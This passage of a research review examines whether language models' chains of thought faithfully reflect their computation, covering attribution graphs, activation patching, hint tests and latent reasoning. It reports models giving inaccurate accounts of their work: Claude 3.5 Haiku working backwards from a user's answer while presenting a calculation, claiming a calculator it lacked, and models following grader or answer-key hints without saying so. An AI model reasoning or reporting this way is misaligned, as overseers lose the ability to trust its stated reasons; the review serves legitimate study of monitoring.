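Here x(ℓ) is the model's activation vector at layer ℓ, a(ℓ) lists how active each feature is, and ŷ(ℓ) approximates the feed-forward network's output. JumpReLU sets small values to zero. The two W matrices are learned, and training penalises both approximation error and having many features active at once.

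Replacing the feed-forward networks with the features gives a replacement model, which by itself is a rough copy of the original. For a small 18-layer model, the best version chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts, in a test set that excluded the easiest tokens. To study a particular prompt, the researchers correct the copy by adding "error nodes", which contain whatever the features failed to reproduce and which nobody can interpret. They also use the original model's attention patterns. The corrected copy gives exactly the original's output on that prompt, but it may compute that output differently.

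Fixing attention makes the influence of one feature on another easy to calculate. The edge from feature s to a later feature t is

A(s→t) = a(s) · w(s→t)

where a(s) is the activity of s and w(s→t) is the strength of the connection. The edges into a feature add up to its total input. The researchers then prune the graph, which typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and loses a fifth of the explained behaviour. Finally, they label the remaining features by looking at texts that activate them, and group similar features by hand.

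The result is a hypothesis about the original model, which the researchers test by changing features in that model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example. Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, a step the model never wrote down, and the Texas features helped produce "Austin". The graph also showed a direct path from Dallas to Austin. In an interchange intervention, the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, and the model answered "Sacramento".

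### A calculation, a guess and an answer worked out backwards

Lindsey and colleagues used these graphs to examine three short chains of thought by Haiku, which is not a reasoning model but can write out steps before answering. In one, Haiku had to calculate the square root of 0.64. The graph showed that the model got the digit 8 by taking the square root of 64, so the written step matched the computation.

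In another case, Haiku needed the cosine of 23423, which it can't calculate directly. According to the trace, it had used a calculator, but it had none. The graph contained no sign of any calculation, and Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model was guessing. They acknowledge that the graph could have missed something, such as a preference for digits that are common among cosines.

The remaining case used the same cosine, but the user claimed to have worked out the final answer by hand and gotten 4. In its trace, Haiku gave the cosine as 0.8 and multiplied it by 5. According to the graph, the model got 0.8 by dividing the user's 4 by 5, the number it was about to multiply by. If the angle is in radians, the true cosine is about 0.755, so 0.8 is correct to one decimal place. A reader who checked the cosine with a calculator might have accepted the step without suspecting where the number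 came from.

Two experiments support this reading. In the first, suppressing the features for 4, 5 or division by 5 moved the model's output away from 0.8. In the second, the researchers changed the answer the user suggested. In the cosine problem, the trace always ended at the suggested answer, but in the square-root problem the model always computed 8 and reached the right answer, despite some second-guessing.

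Changing the suggested answer shows that it determines the result, and this test requires no access to the network. The graph also shows that Haiku reaches the result by a division, which the trace presents as a cosine. It does not explain why Haiku used the suggestion, because that depends on attention, which the method holds fixed. Because the researchers chose these prompts with a clear idea of what they might find, the cases show that a model can do each of these things, but not how often it does.

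### Two accounts of 36 + 59

In another example, the graph for Haiku adding 36 and 59 had two parallel paths. One used features for adding something near 36 to something near 60, and produced an estimate near 92. The other got the last digit from a memorised table, in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Combining the two results gives 95.

When the user asked Haiku how it got 95, it replied that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. The graph for 95 in this conversation showed the same two paths as before and no carrying. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to describe addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to add by a separate process.

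This is good evidence that a model's description of a single forward pass can be wrong. It is weaker evidence about traces, because Haiku gave its explanation after the answer, so the explanation could not have influenced it. If Haiku had written out the ones, the carry and the tens before answering, later passes could have used each number. Zhu and colleagues' multiplication model used a written carry this way. The step "36 + 59 = 95" is also accurate if it is read as reporting only the inputs and the result.

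### Predicting errors from the graph of a step

Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025) tested whether graphs reveal anything systematic about written steps, which case studies can't show. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, they trained a classifier to predict from a step's graph whether the step was correct. They used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct rather than a reasoning model because backtracking would make single steps harder to isolate.

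They built a graph for each step, kept the nodes and edges that accounted for about 80% of the influence on the output, and reduced the result to a list of numbers. Some describe the graph as a whole, such as how many features are active and how certain the next-token prediction is. Others give the features' average and maximum activity, their influence, and how many are active in each layer. The rest describe the graph's shape, such as its density and whether a few nodes act as hubs. The classifier received only these numbers, with no information about what any feature means.

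The tasks were logical expressions, arithmetic expressions and GSM8K school mathematics problems. For the first two, the researchers kept a step only if a program and a larger language model both labelled it correct or both labelled it incorrect. The table gives the AUROC, which is the chance (in per cent) that the classifier rates a random incorrect step as more likely to be wrong than a random correct one. Random guessing would score 50.

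| Task | Graph | Best other method | Probe on activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical expressions | 75.9 | 58.8 | 53.6 |
| Arithmetic | 92.5 | 76.5 | 54.4 |
| School mathematics | 70.2 | 62.6 | 56.0 |

The graphs contain information about errors, but the comparison with probes may overstate the graphs' advantage, since the probes saw only the average activation over a step. The classifier would be hard to use in practice because, to catch 95% of the errors, it would have to flag 37% of correct steps in arithmetic and 80% in school mathematics. A classifier trained on arithmetic scored only 57.0 on school mathematics, and one trained on school mathematics scored 45.8 on logic, which is worse than guessing. Training on all three tasks together restored most of the performance.

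The shape of the graph mattered least, although Zhao and colleagues call these patterns structural fingerprints of error. On arithmetic, removing the numbers that describe shape lowered the score from 92.5 to 90.9, while removing those that describe features lowered it to 88.3.

The researchers also corrected some errors by changing features. In one case, Llama had to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). It correctly wrote 5 + 9 = 14, but then multiplied 7 by 14 instead of first adding the other 7. The classifier flagged the second step, and the graph for that step contained an unusually active last-layer feature associated with multiplication. When the researchers set that feature to zero, the model wrote 14 + 7 = 21 and reached the right answer, 147. In another case, they corrected an error by strengthening a feature that was too weak.

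These are two case studies, and the first has a simple explanation. Suppressing a multiplication feature just before the model writes a multiplication makes some other operation likely, and addition was the only sensible alternative here. The result shows that the feature helped the model choose to multiply, but not why it chose wrongly.

A step can be wrong without misreporting the computation. "7 × 14 = 98" breaks the order of operations, but the model may well have multiplied 7 by 14, as it wrote. Conversely, Haiku's 0.8 was roughly correct but didn't come from the calculation the step described. Zhao and colleagues' classifier predicts whether a trace is valid, so it can't by itself detect steps that misreport the computation.

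### Copying features into a run without steps

Another approach is to take features from a run with step-by-step reasoning and insert them into a run without it. A sparse autoencoder is a network that represents a vector of activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned set, then rebuilds the vector from them. It describes only the activations at one place in the model, whereas a transcoder imitates what part of the model does to its input.

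Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2025), in *How does Chain of Thought Think?*, used sparse autoencoders on two small language models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-2.8B. They gave each model school mathematics problems, either alone or after three worked examples. They then copied selected features from the run with examples into the run without them, at the last token in layer 2, and measured how much the log probability of the correct answer changed.

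In the larger model, copying the 20 features that differed most between the runs usually raised the answer's log probability. When there were more features to choose from, copying just two raised it by about 3.2, making the answer roughly 25 times as probable if the logarithms are natural. In the smaller model, the effects varied widely and were often negative. Chen and colleagues conclude that chain of thought makes reasoning more faithful, but only in sufficiently large models.

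The experiment doesn't support that conclusion. The features came from the end of the prompt, before the model had written any steps of its own, so the experiment could detect an effect of the worked examples but not of a trace. The examples may have taught the model only what form an answer takes. Features chosen at random also often worked better than those that differed most. Chen and colleagues take this to mean that useful information is spread over many features, but it could also mean that almost any push towards the activations of the longer prompt helps. Chen and colleagues also trained separate autoencoders for the two kinds of prompt, and unless the features of one correspond to those of the other, swapping them would mix unrelated features. A test with features from a different problem would have helped to separate these explanations. Two models are also too few to locate a size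 threshold.

### Copying activations from a written trace

A more recent experiment does take activations from written steps, and includes better controls. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026) gave 32 simple word problems to Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model not trained for reasoning. Each problem came after an example that either showed the steps or gave the answer directly. The researchers took the output of each attention head at every token of the trace and copied it into the run without a trace, just after "The answer is", where the model writes its answer.

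No single head had a meaningful effect. The researchers therefore sorted the trace's tokens by part of speech, picked the three most effective heads for each category, and copied the outputs of all the selected heads at once. They measured how close the predictions came to those of the run with a trace. They also measured how much of the trace's benefit to the right answer the copying recovered:

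recovery = (M_patched − M_without) / (M_with − M_without)

M is the correct answer's score minus the highest score of any other answer, before the model converts the scores into probabilities. Copying activations from the same problem had the largest effect on both measures. Copying them from a different problem had a weaker effect, and random activations did not produce the improvement.

So the effect depends on the content of the activations, not just on disturbing the heads. But a trace for the same problem usually contains the answer, and heads at its later tokens may carry that answer to the other run. The weaker result with a different problem fits this explanation. The effect that remains may come from general preparation for giving a numerical answer.

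Dura and colleagues then switched off the selected heads, which they chose here by closeness to the predictions of the run with a trace. The table shows how many of the 32 problems the model solved.

| Heads switched off | With a trace | Without a trace | Equation only |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | 10 | 11 |
| Selected using the same problem | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| Selected using a different problem | 3 | 2 | 2 |
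| Selected using random activations | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Chosen at random | 12 | 5 | 11 |

Switching off the selected heads cut the number of correct answers from 21 to 0, while switching off random heads left 12. Heads selected for their response to random activations were nearly as important, with only 4 correct answers left when they were off. Dura and colleagues suggest that the selection procedure tends to find heads that are sensitive to any disturbance, so many of the selected heads may be ones the model needs for almost everything. Switching them off also made the model leave out the closing phrase or mix in numbers from the example. The study shows that written steps leave usable information in the activations, but it doesn't show whether any step describes the computation that produced it.

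### Comparing internal and written content

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, compare the text of a trace with words read from the activations behind it. They use a tool called the Jacobian lens, which Wes Gurnee's group introduced in 2026. For each layer, it estimates how a small change in the activations would affect the final layer at that token and later ones, averaged over ordinary text:

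J(ℓ) = average over t of Σ ∂h(L, t′)/∂h(ℓ, t), summed over t′ ≥ t

Here h(ℓ, t) is the activation vector at layer ℓ and token t, and L is the last layer. Multiplying an activation by J(ℓ) and converting the result to token probabilities in the usual way shows which words that activation makes the model more likely to produce.

The researchers divided each trace into five equal phases and compared the words read from the activations in each phase with the words in the text. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, the two sets of words changed in more similar ways in traces labelled faithful than in those labelled unfaithful, especially near the end. The researchers then trained a classifier on the words read from the activations and how these changed across layers and phases. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on faithful and unfaithful traces, was about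 74% across five datasets and two models, compared with about 65% for the best competing method for each model.

However, Wang and colleagues recorded activations from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-4B as these models read existing traces, including some by GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In most cases, the model was reading text it hadn't written. Its activations may show what a capable reader notices about a trace, but not whether the trace's steps match the computation that wrote them. A classifier trained on Llama's activations kept 81% to 89% of its accuracy on Qwen's, which fits this interpretation.

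The labels also depend on the text. In one dataset, the model followed a misleading hint in every trace, and a trace was labelled faithful if the model acknowledged following the hint. In the others, experts labelled the traces by reading them. In the first dataset, "text", "provided" and "statement" were among the words that best distinguished faithful traces. These words would naturally come up when a model reads about supplied information. Wang and colleagues did not change any activations, and they left steering models towards faithful reasoning to future work.

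### What a graph leaves out

Attribution graphs come closest of these methods to explaining a written step, because they trace the forward pass that produced it and yield testable predictions. But Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published only successes. If a pathway appears in a graph and survives an intervention, that is fairly good evidence that the model used it, while its absence is only weak evidence that the model didn't. The case for Haiku's backwards division is therefore stronger than the case for its guess.

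A graph that holds attention fixed also can't explain why attention changes. In Kang and colleagues' addition experiments, such changes affected whether the model used an edited number. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) partly addresses this limitation by splitting the query and the key behind each attention score into features and calculating how much each pair of features contributes to the score.

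Kamath and colleagues applied this method to a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The earlier graph showed only that the model answered "B" because it attended to "B". The new graph showed that attention heads attended to options with features that mark them as correct. Weakening those features on the right option and adding them to a wrong one changed the answer. A similar analysis of a written step could show why the model took a number from one place rather than another. But how much a head attends to one position also depends on its scores for the others, and they have no automatic way to find what stopped a head from attending elsewhere.

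Most graphs also explain only one token. The graph for a token in the answer can include edges from earlier positions, so it might show whether the model took a number from the trace or from the question. To explain the whole trace, a researcher would need a graph for every important token and would have to connect the graphs through the sampled tokens. Lindsey and colleagues say that it usually takes one or two hours to understand the overall picture in a successful graph. Even at one hour per graph, studying every token in a 10,000-token trace would take 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work. Resampling could reduce this work by identifying the few sentences worth tracing.

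### Human reading returns with the labels

People label features after reading texts that activate them, and Lindsey and colleagues rely on such labels when they say that Haiku divided by 5. They call their diagrams highly distilled and subjectively determined simplifications. The problem of end-user semantics reappears here, because a reader can misunderstand "divide by 5" on a graph just as easily as "let me reconsider" in a trace.

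Some feature labels are poor. Chen and colleagues had GPT-3.5 describe features, then used the descriptions to predict when each feature would be active. In the larger model, the average correlation between predicted and actual activity was 0.056 with worked examples and −0.013 without them. The researchers treat this difference as evidence that chain of thought makes features more interpretable. The difference is statistically significant, but both correlations are so close to zero that the features are not interpretable in either condition.

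A good label predicts how a feature behaves in texts other than those that suggested the label. Lindsey and colleagues checked their addition features on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, which identifies a feature's meaning much more precisely than a few passages do. The feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 was also active in a list of academic references, where the model had to predict the year in which a journal published its volume 36. The journal was founded in 1960, so the year was 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced that feature with the one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as the labels implied.

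## Whether the answer is reached without the trace

A trace can describe each of its steps correctly and still leave out what decided the answer. Suppose a user adds "my professor thinks it's B" to a chemistry question, and the model writes a page of plausible chemistry that ends in B without mentioning the professor. If the model would otherwise have chosen C, the professor's opinion was a cause of the answer, but the trace doesn't show this. The opinion may have changed the chemistry the model wrote, or it may have influenced the answer without going through the written steps.

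### Hints that change the answer

Researchers use the hint test to look for such omissions. They ask a model a question, then ask it again with a hint towards a wrong answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, they check whether the trace mentions the hint. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an early version in which Miles Turpin's group reordered the options in a prompt so that the right one always came in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked the option in that position, their accuracy fell by as much as 36%, and their explanations never mentioned the order.

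The best-known results come from Yanda Chen's group, which tested two reasoning models in 2025 (summarised in Young 2026, *Lie to Me*). The group added six kinds of hint to questions from MMLU and from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Traces that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so lack of space doesn't explain the omissions. A model that learned to exploit hints for reward during reinforcement learning mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

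Young ran a similar test on 12 open models, including some from late 2025 and early 2026. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then again with each kind of hint, which gives 5,976 runs for each kind. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the trace acknowledged the hint.

| Hint | Runs that switched to the hinted answer | Switches where the trace acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
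| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Tags in the question label this as the answer key | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorised access | 3,232 | 79.4% |

Overall, the traces acknowledged 69.7% of the hints that had changed an answer. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size did not predict this rate well.

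These rates depend heavily on how researchers measure them. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% here and 39% in the earlier study. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. The choice of judge also affects the rate, which for the professor hint was 53.9% with one judge and 97.3% with a method that combined keywords with a panel of three other models.

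Some switches may also have had nothing to do with the hint. The sixth kind of hint only moved the target answer to the first position, and 186 runs switched to it. This roughly indicates how often a small change in the prompt is enough to produce the target answer. That number is small compared with 3,232 switches, but it is more than a quarter of the 650 for the earlier-conversation hint. The low rate for that hint may therefore be partly because the hint didn't influence some of those answers.

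People who see only the final answer miss much more. In *Lie to Me*, about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of final answers contained words related to the hint. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines 10,506 cases in which these models followed a hint to a wrong answer. In 55.4% of them, the trace contained hint-related words but the final answer did not, and in 11.8% neither did.

Whether a trace mentions a hint doesn't show how much the hint influenced the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) measures the correlation between whether a trace acknowledges an authority's opinion and how strongly activation patching changes that opinion's effect. The correlation was almost zero (0.006), but the paper describes the result as inconclusive because it is based on only about 30 traces.

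### What an explanation may leave out

Barez and colleagues use such results to argue that a chain of thought is not enough to explain a model's answer without further checks. They estimate that 21.7% of 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought rely on it as an account of the model's computation. They consider an explanation faithful if it is a correct causal abstraction. Its steps must be causally relevant, the answer must depend on them, and they must include every critical cause. They also ask for sound reasoning but relax this requirement because a model can itself reason badly.

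A forward pass does many things at once, while a trace puts one sentence after another. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, for example, it combined two parallel paths, but its later description of the method mentioned neither. Barez and colleagues argue that if much of a model's computation is parallel, a trace can record only part of it. They class such a trace as incomplete, or "lossy, not false".

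Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, start from the same fact and reach a more favourable conclusion. They argue that any account of distributed computation in ordinary language has to compress it, so a trace that omits a hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful. The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, because Barez and colleagues accept that a trace need not put every internal computation into words.

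Under causal abstraction, an explanation can leave out detail and still be correct, depending on what is missing. Haiku's account of carrying the 1 was wrong because it described steps that had not happened, not because the computation was parallel. So a trace can be a correct partial explanation of a parallel computation, although parallelism limits how much the trace can contain.

Omitting a hint from the trace is more serious if the hint affects the answer directly. Removing the hint could then change the answer even with every written step left in place, and nothing in the trace would lead a reader to expect that. If the hint affects the answer only by changing what the model writes, the trace may still correctly describe how the steps led to the answer, but it would not explain why the model took those steps.

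Mediation analysis can separate these cases, and *Making Reasoning Matter* (2024) had already applied it to chains of thought. Zaman and Srivastava used traces that did not mention the hint, and measured both its direct effect on the answer and its indirect effect through the trace. In three small Llama and Gemma models, the professor hint had a clear indirect effect on all three datasets, often about as large as the direct one. Tags that stated the answer worked mostly directly, while black squares beside the correct options in worked examples worked mostly through the trace.

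The reasoning model Qwen3-32B was an exception. When the researchers took the traces it wrote after seeing the tags and put them after the original question, the hinted answer became less likely. The tags seem to have changed the answer despite the trace, which is the study's clearest sign that they can affect the answer without acting through the trace.

The indirect effects are weaker evidence than they look. As in Macar and colleagues' experiment with transplanted reasoning, a trace could push the model towards B even if the model had already chosen B and wrote the steps to justify it. Zaman and Srivastava also relied on a model to identify traces that didn't mention the hint, but only 36% of the mentions that model reported were real, and it missed 69% of the real ones.

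They also argue for incompleteness on the grounds that if a model leaves the hint out for brevity, some of its other traces for the same question should include it. When Gemma-3-4B was given the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 traces mentioned it was close to 90%. But 16 traces would give that result if each had an independent 13% chance of mentioning the hint. The result shows that the model can mention the hint, but does not show whether the other 87% of traces were accurate.

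### Answers found in the activations

A trace would also be a poor explanation if the answer were already in the model's activations and the written steps made no difference. Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, looked for answers in the activations of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They gave the models 1,319 school math problems, with instructions either to reason step by step or to give only the final number. They then copied the activation vector at one token of the step-by-step trace into the answer-only run, at the same layer and at the last position of the prompt, and let the model continue as usual.

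| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct with steps | 84.6% | 89.2% |
| Correct with only an answer | 8.7% | 19.8% |
| At least one copied vector led to the right answer | 99.5% | 99.7% |

The last row includes problems the model got wrong in its trace. For Llama, at least one copied vector led to the right answer on all but six of these problems. Mehrafarin and colleagues conclude that the activations often contain enough information to solve a problem even when the written reasoning fails.

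However, a problem counts toward the 99.5% if any one attempt succeeded, and the researchers tried every token of the trace in about half the layers. Single attempts succeeded roughly 20% to 35% of the time, depending on the layer. The content of the vectors did matter, because when the researchers replaced the successful vectors with random ones of the same length, only 20.7% of the replacements worked.

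When a copied vector made Llama write out full reasoning, despite the instruction not to, its answer was right 62.5% of the time. When it gave only an answer, it was right 10.8% of the time, barely more than the 8.7% it scored without any copying. Vectors from the first quarter of the trace worked best. Copying from the best single token and layer there solved up to 80% of problems if the model had room to write, which is close to Llama's normal accuracy with steps. Many of the vectors may therefore simply have carried an instruction to start reasoning about the problem, which was still in the prompt, rather than a hidden solution. If so, the experiment is better evidence that the model needs to write steps than that it can do without them.

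Other researchers train probes to decode an answer from activations partway through a trace, but a probe can read information that the model never uses. Suppose a probe predicts a final answer of B after a tenth of the trace. The model may have settled on B, or B may be a first guess that the remaining steps could overturn. The activations may also encode only the subject of the question, while the probe has learned which answers usually go with that subject. Even if the model settled on B early, it might take its final answer from the last line of the trace. To find out, a researcher would have to change the decoded information and the text one at a time, holding the other fixed, and see which change the answer follows.

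In *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma-2-9B which bracket should come next in a nested sequence. The model never gave the right answer, even though a probe on its activations correctly identified the number of open brackets 82% of the time. The probe's task was easy, though, because it read the activations at the end of steps such as "stack depth is 2", where the text had just stated the number.

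*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) supports the same distinction between presence and use. The researchers compared the sparse-autoencoder features active when a model answers directly with those active when it answers after a trace. They then removed the shared features from the direct run and measured how far the answer's probability fell. Across five models, a large overlap made a large causal effect only 8% more likely than the base rate. Removing shared features did lower the probability far more than removing random ones. But both runs had reached the same answer, and the researchers read the features at the point of answering, so some of the shared features probably just represented that answer. The effect of removing those features would not show that the two runs had reached the answer in the same way.

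### Harder problems and later steps

A single forward pass can perform only a limited number of sequential operations, so a model should depend more on its trace as problems get harder. Jia and Mu (2026) tested this in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*. They took traces that had led to correct answers, inserted an error into one step, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. Some errors were wrong numbers, and others were statements such as a confident claim that a wrong option was correct. The table gives each model's normal accuracy, followed by the share of edited traces that ended in a wrong answer.

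| Questions | Gemma-2-9B | Llama 3.1 8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 86.5%, 3.9% | 55.3%, 12.4% | 38.5%, 5.1% |
| General knowledge | 74.8%, 22.3% | 40.8%, 62.8% | 52.4%, 2.7% |
| Hard reasoning tasks | 57.9%, 40.9% | 40.1%, 65.5% | 20.2%, 16.8% |

In Gemma and Llama, errors in the trace led to wrong answers more often on the harder question sets. This pattern also held among knowledge questions that shared one format, where Gemma's rate ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology to 53.7% in global facts. Wrong numbers led Gemma to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases in school mathematics and 64.5% in a harder arithmetic task. Errors led to wrong answers much less often in DeepSeek's model, the only one of the three trained for reasoning, and its rates did not rise steadily with difficulty.

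Jia and Mu report that difficulty accounts for 98.8% of the explained variation and the type of error for 0.8%. These figures compare the two factors with each other, so they don't mean that difficulty predicts the outcome of almost every edit. The study's labels also somewhat exaggerate how much the spread of errors increases with difficulty. Two people who checked a random sample found that errors had spread in 24% of the hard reasoning cases, compared with 44% under the study's labels. They found rates of 15% for knowledge questions and 0% for school mathematics, so the order stayed the same.

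The results fit the idea that models need their traces more on hard problems, but a model may also use its written steps just as much on easy problems and reject the bad ones, because it can recognise a mistake more easily when it knows how to solve the problem. In what Jia and Mu call "silent bypass", the model ignores an error and continues correctly, but it is still writing steps and may be using all the others. In Kang and colleagues' addition experiments, one remaining correct copy of a number was often enough to preserve the original result. Therefore, even if errors in the trace rarely change the answer on easy problems, the model may still be using other parts of the trace.

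Earlier errors also led to wrong answers more often. The rate was 33.5% for errors a quarter of the way through the trace, 27.4% for those halfway through, and 22.5% for those three quarters of the way through. Part of this decline occurs because an early error has more later steps to affect. Errors spread 19.7% of the time when one or two steps remained, and 41.0% of the time when at least nine remained.

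Ye and colleagues also claim that a trace's influence declines towards its end. They tested Gemma-2-9B, Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, none of which is a reasoning model, on brackets, simple logic and school mathematics. They put an error in one step, cut off the rest of the trace, and measured the gap between the score of the right answer and that of its nearest rival:

decay = 100 × (gap with the full trace − gap after the error) / |gap with the full trace|

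If an error reduces the gap from 4 to 1, the decay is 75%. The "reasoning horizon" is the step, excluding the first, where an error does the most damage on average. Ye and colleagues place it 70% to 85% of the way through a trace and suggest that developers could cut what follows.

The paper's table is less consistent. The horizon falls at step 5 or 6 of 8 in mathematics, at step 9 or 11 of 12 for brackets, and at step 11 or 16 of 16 in logic. For two of the three models, the most influential step in the logic task was the last one, so there was no later decline. Cutting the trace also mixes two effects, as the paper acknowledges. An error at step 10 may do little damage because the model doesn't use step 10, or because the first nine steps already contain enough to answer.

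Gemma answered 99% of the logic questions correctly, yet errors in the trace widened the gap in favour of the right answer by about 52% on average. Ye and colleagues infer that Gemma had already computed the answer and that the trace only interfered. But one of their edits changes "Every wumpus is a zumpus" to "No wumpus is a zumpus", and when the right answer is "False", an incorrect negative statement might push the model towards it. The shorter trace might also have helped by itself.

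When Zhao and colleagues altered numbers in the trace and made the model answer immediately, later steps tended to matter more. The direction of this trend seems to depend on whether the model can continue after the error and on where the trace first states its answer, so neither study establishes a general rule about late steps.

### Influence at the positions of the trace

Changes to the text cannot reveal how much the activations behind it contribute. Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, replaced the activations at the trace's positions, one layer at a time, with activations from a run without the trace. They compared the fall in the answer's log probability with the fall after the same change at random positions elsewhere:

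mediation index = max(0, trace drop − control drop) / (trace drop + control drop)

In most models, the index was above zero in only a few layers. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues call these ranges of layers "reasoning windows". The index averaged 0.082 for Phi-4-mini-reasoning and 0.0065 for the much larger Phi-4, which had no special training for reasoning. In the larger Qwen3 models, the average was close to zero.

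The index depends on the relative sizes of two drops, so drops of 0.9 and 0.1 give the same value, 0.8, as drops of 0.009 and 0.001. It therefore doesn't measure the share of an effect that passes through the trace. The researchers point out that a low value doesn't prove that the model bypassed the trace, because attention in earlier layers may already have moved the information to other positions. They also tested only 10 to 20 questions per task and used text from the datasets in place of traces written by the models. The index was almost zero for a set of questions about common misconceptions, but the "trace" there was only the sentence "Let's think step by step", which contained no reasoning for the model to use or bypass.

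In *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) studied a user suggestion that affected models' answers but usually went unmentioned in their responses. They asked Gemma-4-E4B and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B whether the author of a personal story was in the wrong. In half of the prompts, the user added, "I think the author is in the wrong but curious what you think." This lowered accuracy from 76.2% to 72.6% for Gemma and from 72.3% to 62.5% for DeepSeek's model. A keyword search of 500 responses from each model found that 4 of Gemma's and 113 of the DeepSeek model's explicitly mentioned the suggestion.

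The researchers kept each response fixed and ran it through the model with and without the suggestion in the prompt. They compared the next-token probabilities at every position. A trained module helped them find where the suggestion had its effect. The positions it identified were mainly in the prompt's final question, which asks whether the author is in the wrong, and at spaces, line breaks and punctuation in the response.

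They then tested these positions by patching activations between the two versions of the prompt. Recovery is the percentage by which a patch reduces the difference in next-token probabilities, measured by KL divergence. If patching reduces the divergence from 0.10 to 0.08, for example, recovery is 20%. Patching both the question and the filler tokens recovered 16.2% in Gemma and 19.3% in DeepSeek's model. Patching the same number of random positions recovered much less, so these tokens carry some of the influence, even though a reader wouldn't look for it in filler such as a line break.

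More than 80% of the difference remains unexplained. Some of it may come from the ordinary words of the response, which the researchers did not patch in this test. Later positions can also attend directly to the user's suggestion in the prompt, regardless of the activations at the question and the line breaks. Even the trained module, which could change the activations at every position, recovered only 47.8% in DeepSeek's model.

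The percentages also leave out any effect the suggestion has by changing the words, because the experiment keeps the response the same in both runs. In normal use, a small change in probability can lead the model to write a different word. In one story about a delayed flight, removing the suggestion's effect at a single indentation made Gemma more likely to write that the flight attendants' "behavior" was poor, rather than their "service". A sentence about bad behaviour makes the author look less at fault, and the model may then base its verdict on that sentence. The suggestion would then have reached the answer through the trace, but a reader could not tell what had caused the choice of word.

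## Traces made of vectors instead of words

Some language models reason by passing vectors from one step to the next, without turning them into words, before they answer. Researchers call this continuous or latent reasoning. Such a trace has no ordinary meaning that could mislead a reader. If the vectors mean anything, their meaning must be the information that later steps extract from them.

### How a vector takes the place of a token

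Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, introduced a model of this kind called Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought". In an ordinary model, the last layer's vector h(t) at position t determines which token x(t+1) is likely to be drawn, and the vector e for that token becomes the next input:

next input = e(x(t+1)), with x(t+1) drawn from softmax(W · h(t))

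W is a learned matrix, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. Coconut skips the token:

next input = h(t)

A marker after the question switches the model into this mode, and another marker switches it back to text after a fixed number of vectors.

The vector enters at the bottom layer, as a sampled token does, so a longer trace still gives the model more successive steps. Later positions can also attend to the vector. Coconut therefore keeps a sequence of states that later steps use, which is how Levy and colleagues describe a written trace. Its steps have no text, so a researcher can't edit their wording, and the same question always produces the same vectors, so a researcher can't resample a step either. But because no step involves choosing a token, researchers can compute ordinary derivatives through the whole trace.

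Coconut still needs written reasoning for training. The model first learns from full written solutions. Training then replaces the first step with vectors, then the first two, and so on until no written steps remain. Only the remaining text is scored, so a vector has to help the model predict that text but doesn't have to encode the step it replaced.

The table shows the accuracy of GPT-2, a small language model, on GSM8K's school mathematics problems and on ProsQA after several kinds of training. Each ProsQA problem lists statements that relate invented categories, such as "grimpus" and "rorpus", and the model has to find a chain of statements that links an individual to a category.

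| Training | GSM8K | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|
| Written steps | 42.9% | 77.5% |
| Answers only | 16.5% | 76.7% |
| Coconut | 34.1% | 97.0% |
| Same curriculum, pause tokens instead of vectors | 24.1% | 96.6% |
| Same curriculum, nothing instead of vectors | 21.6% | 95.5% |

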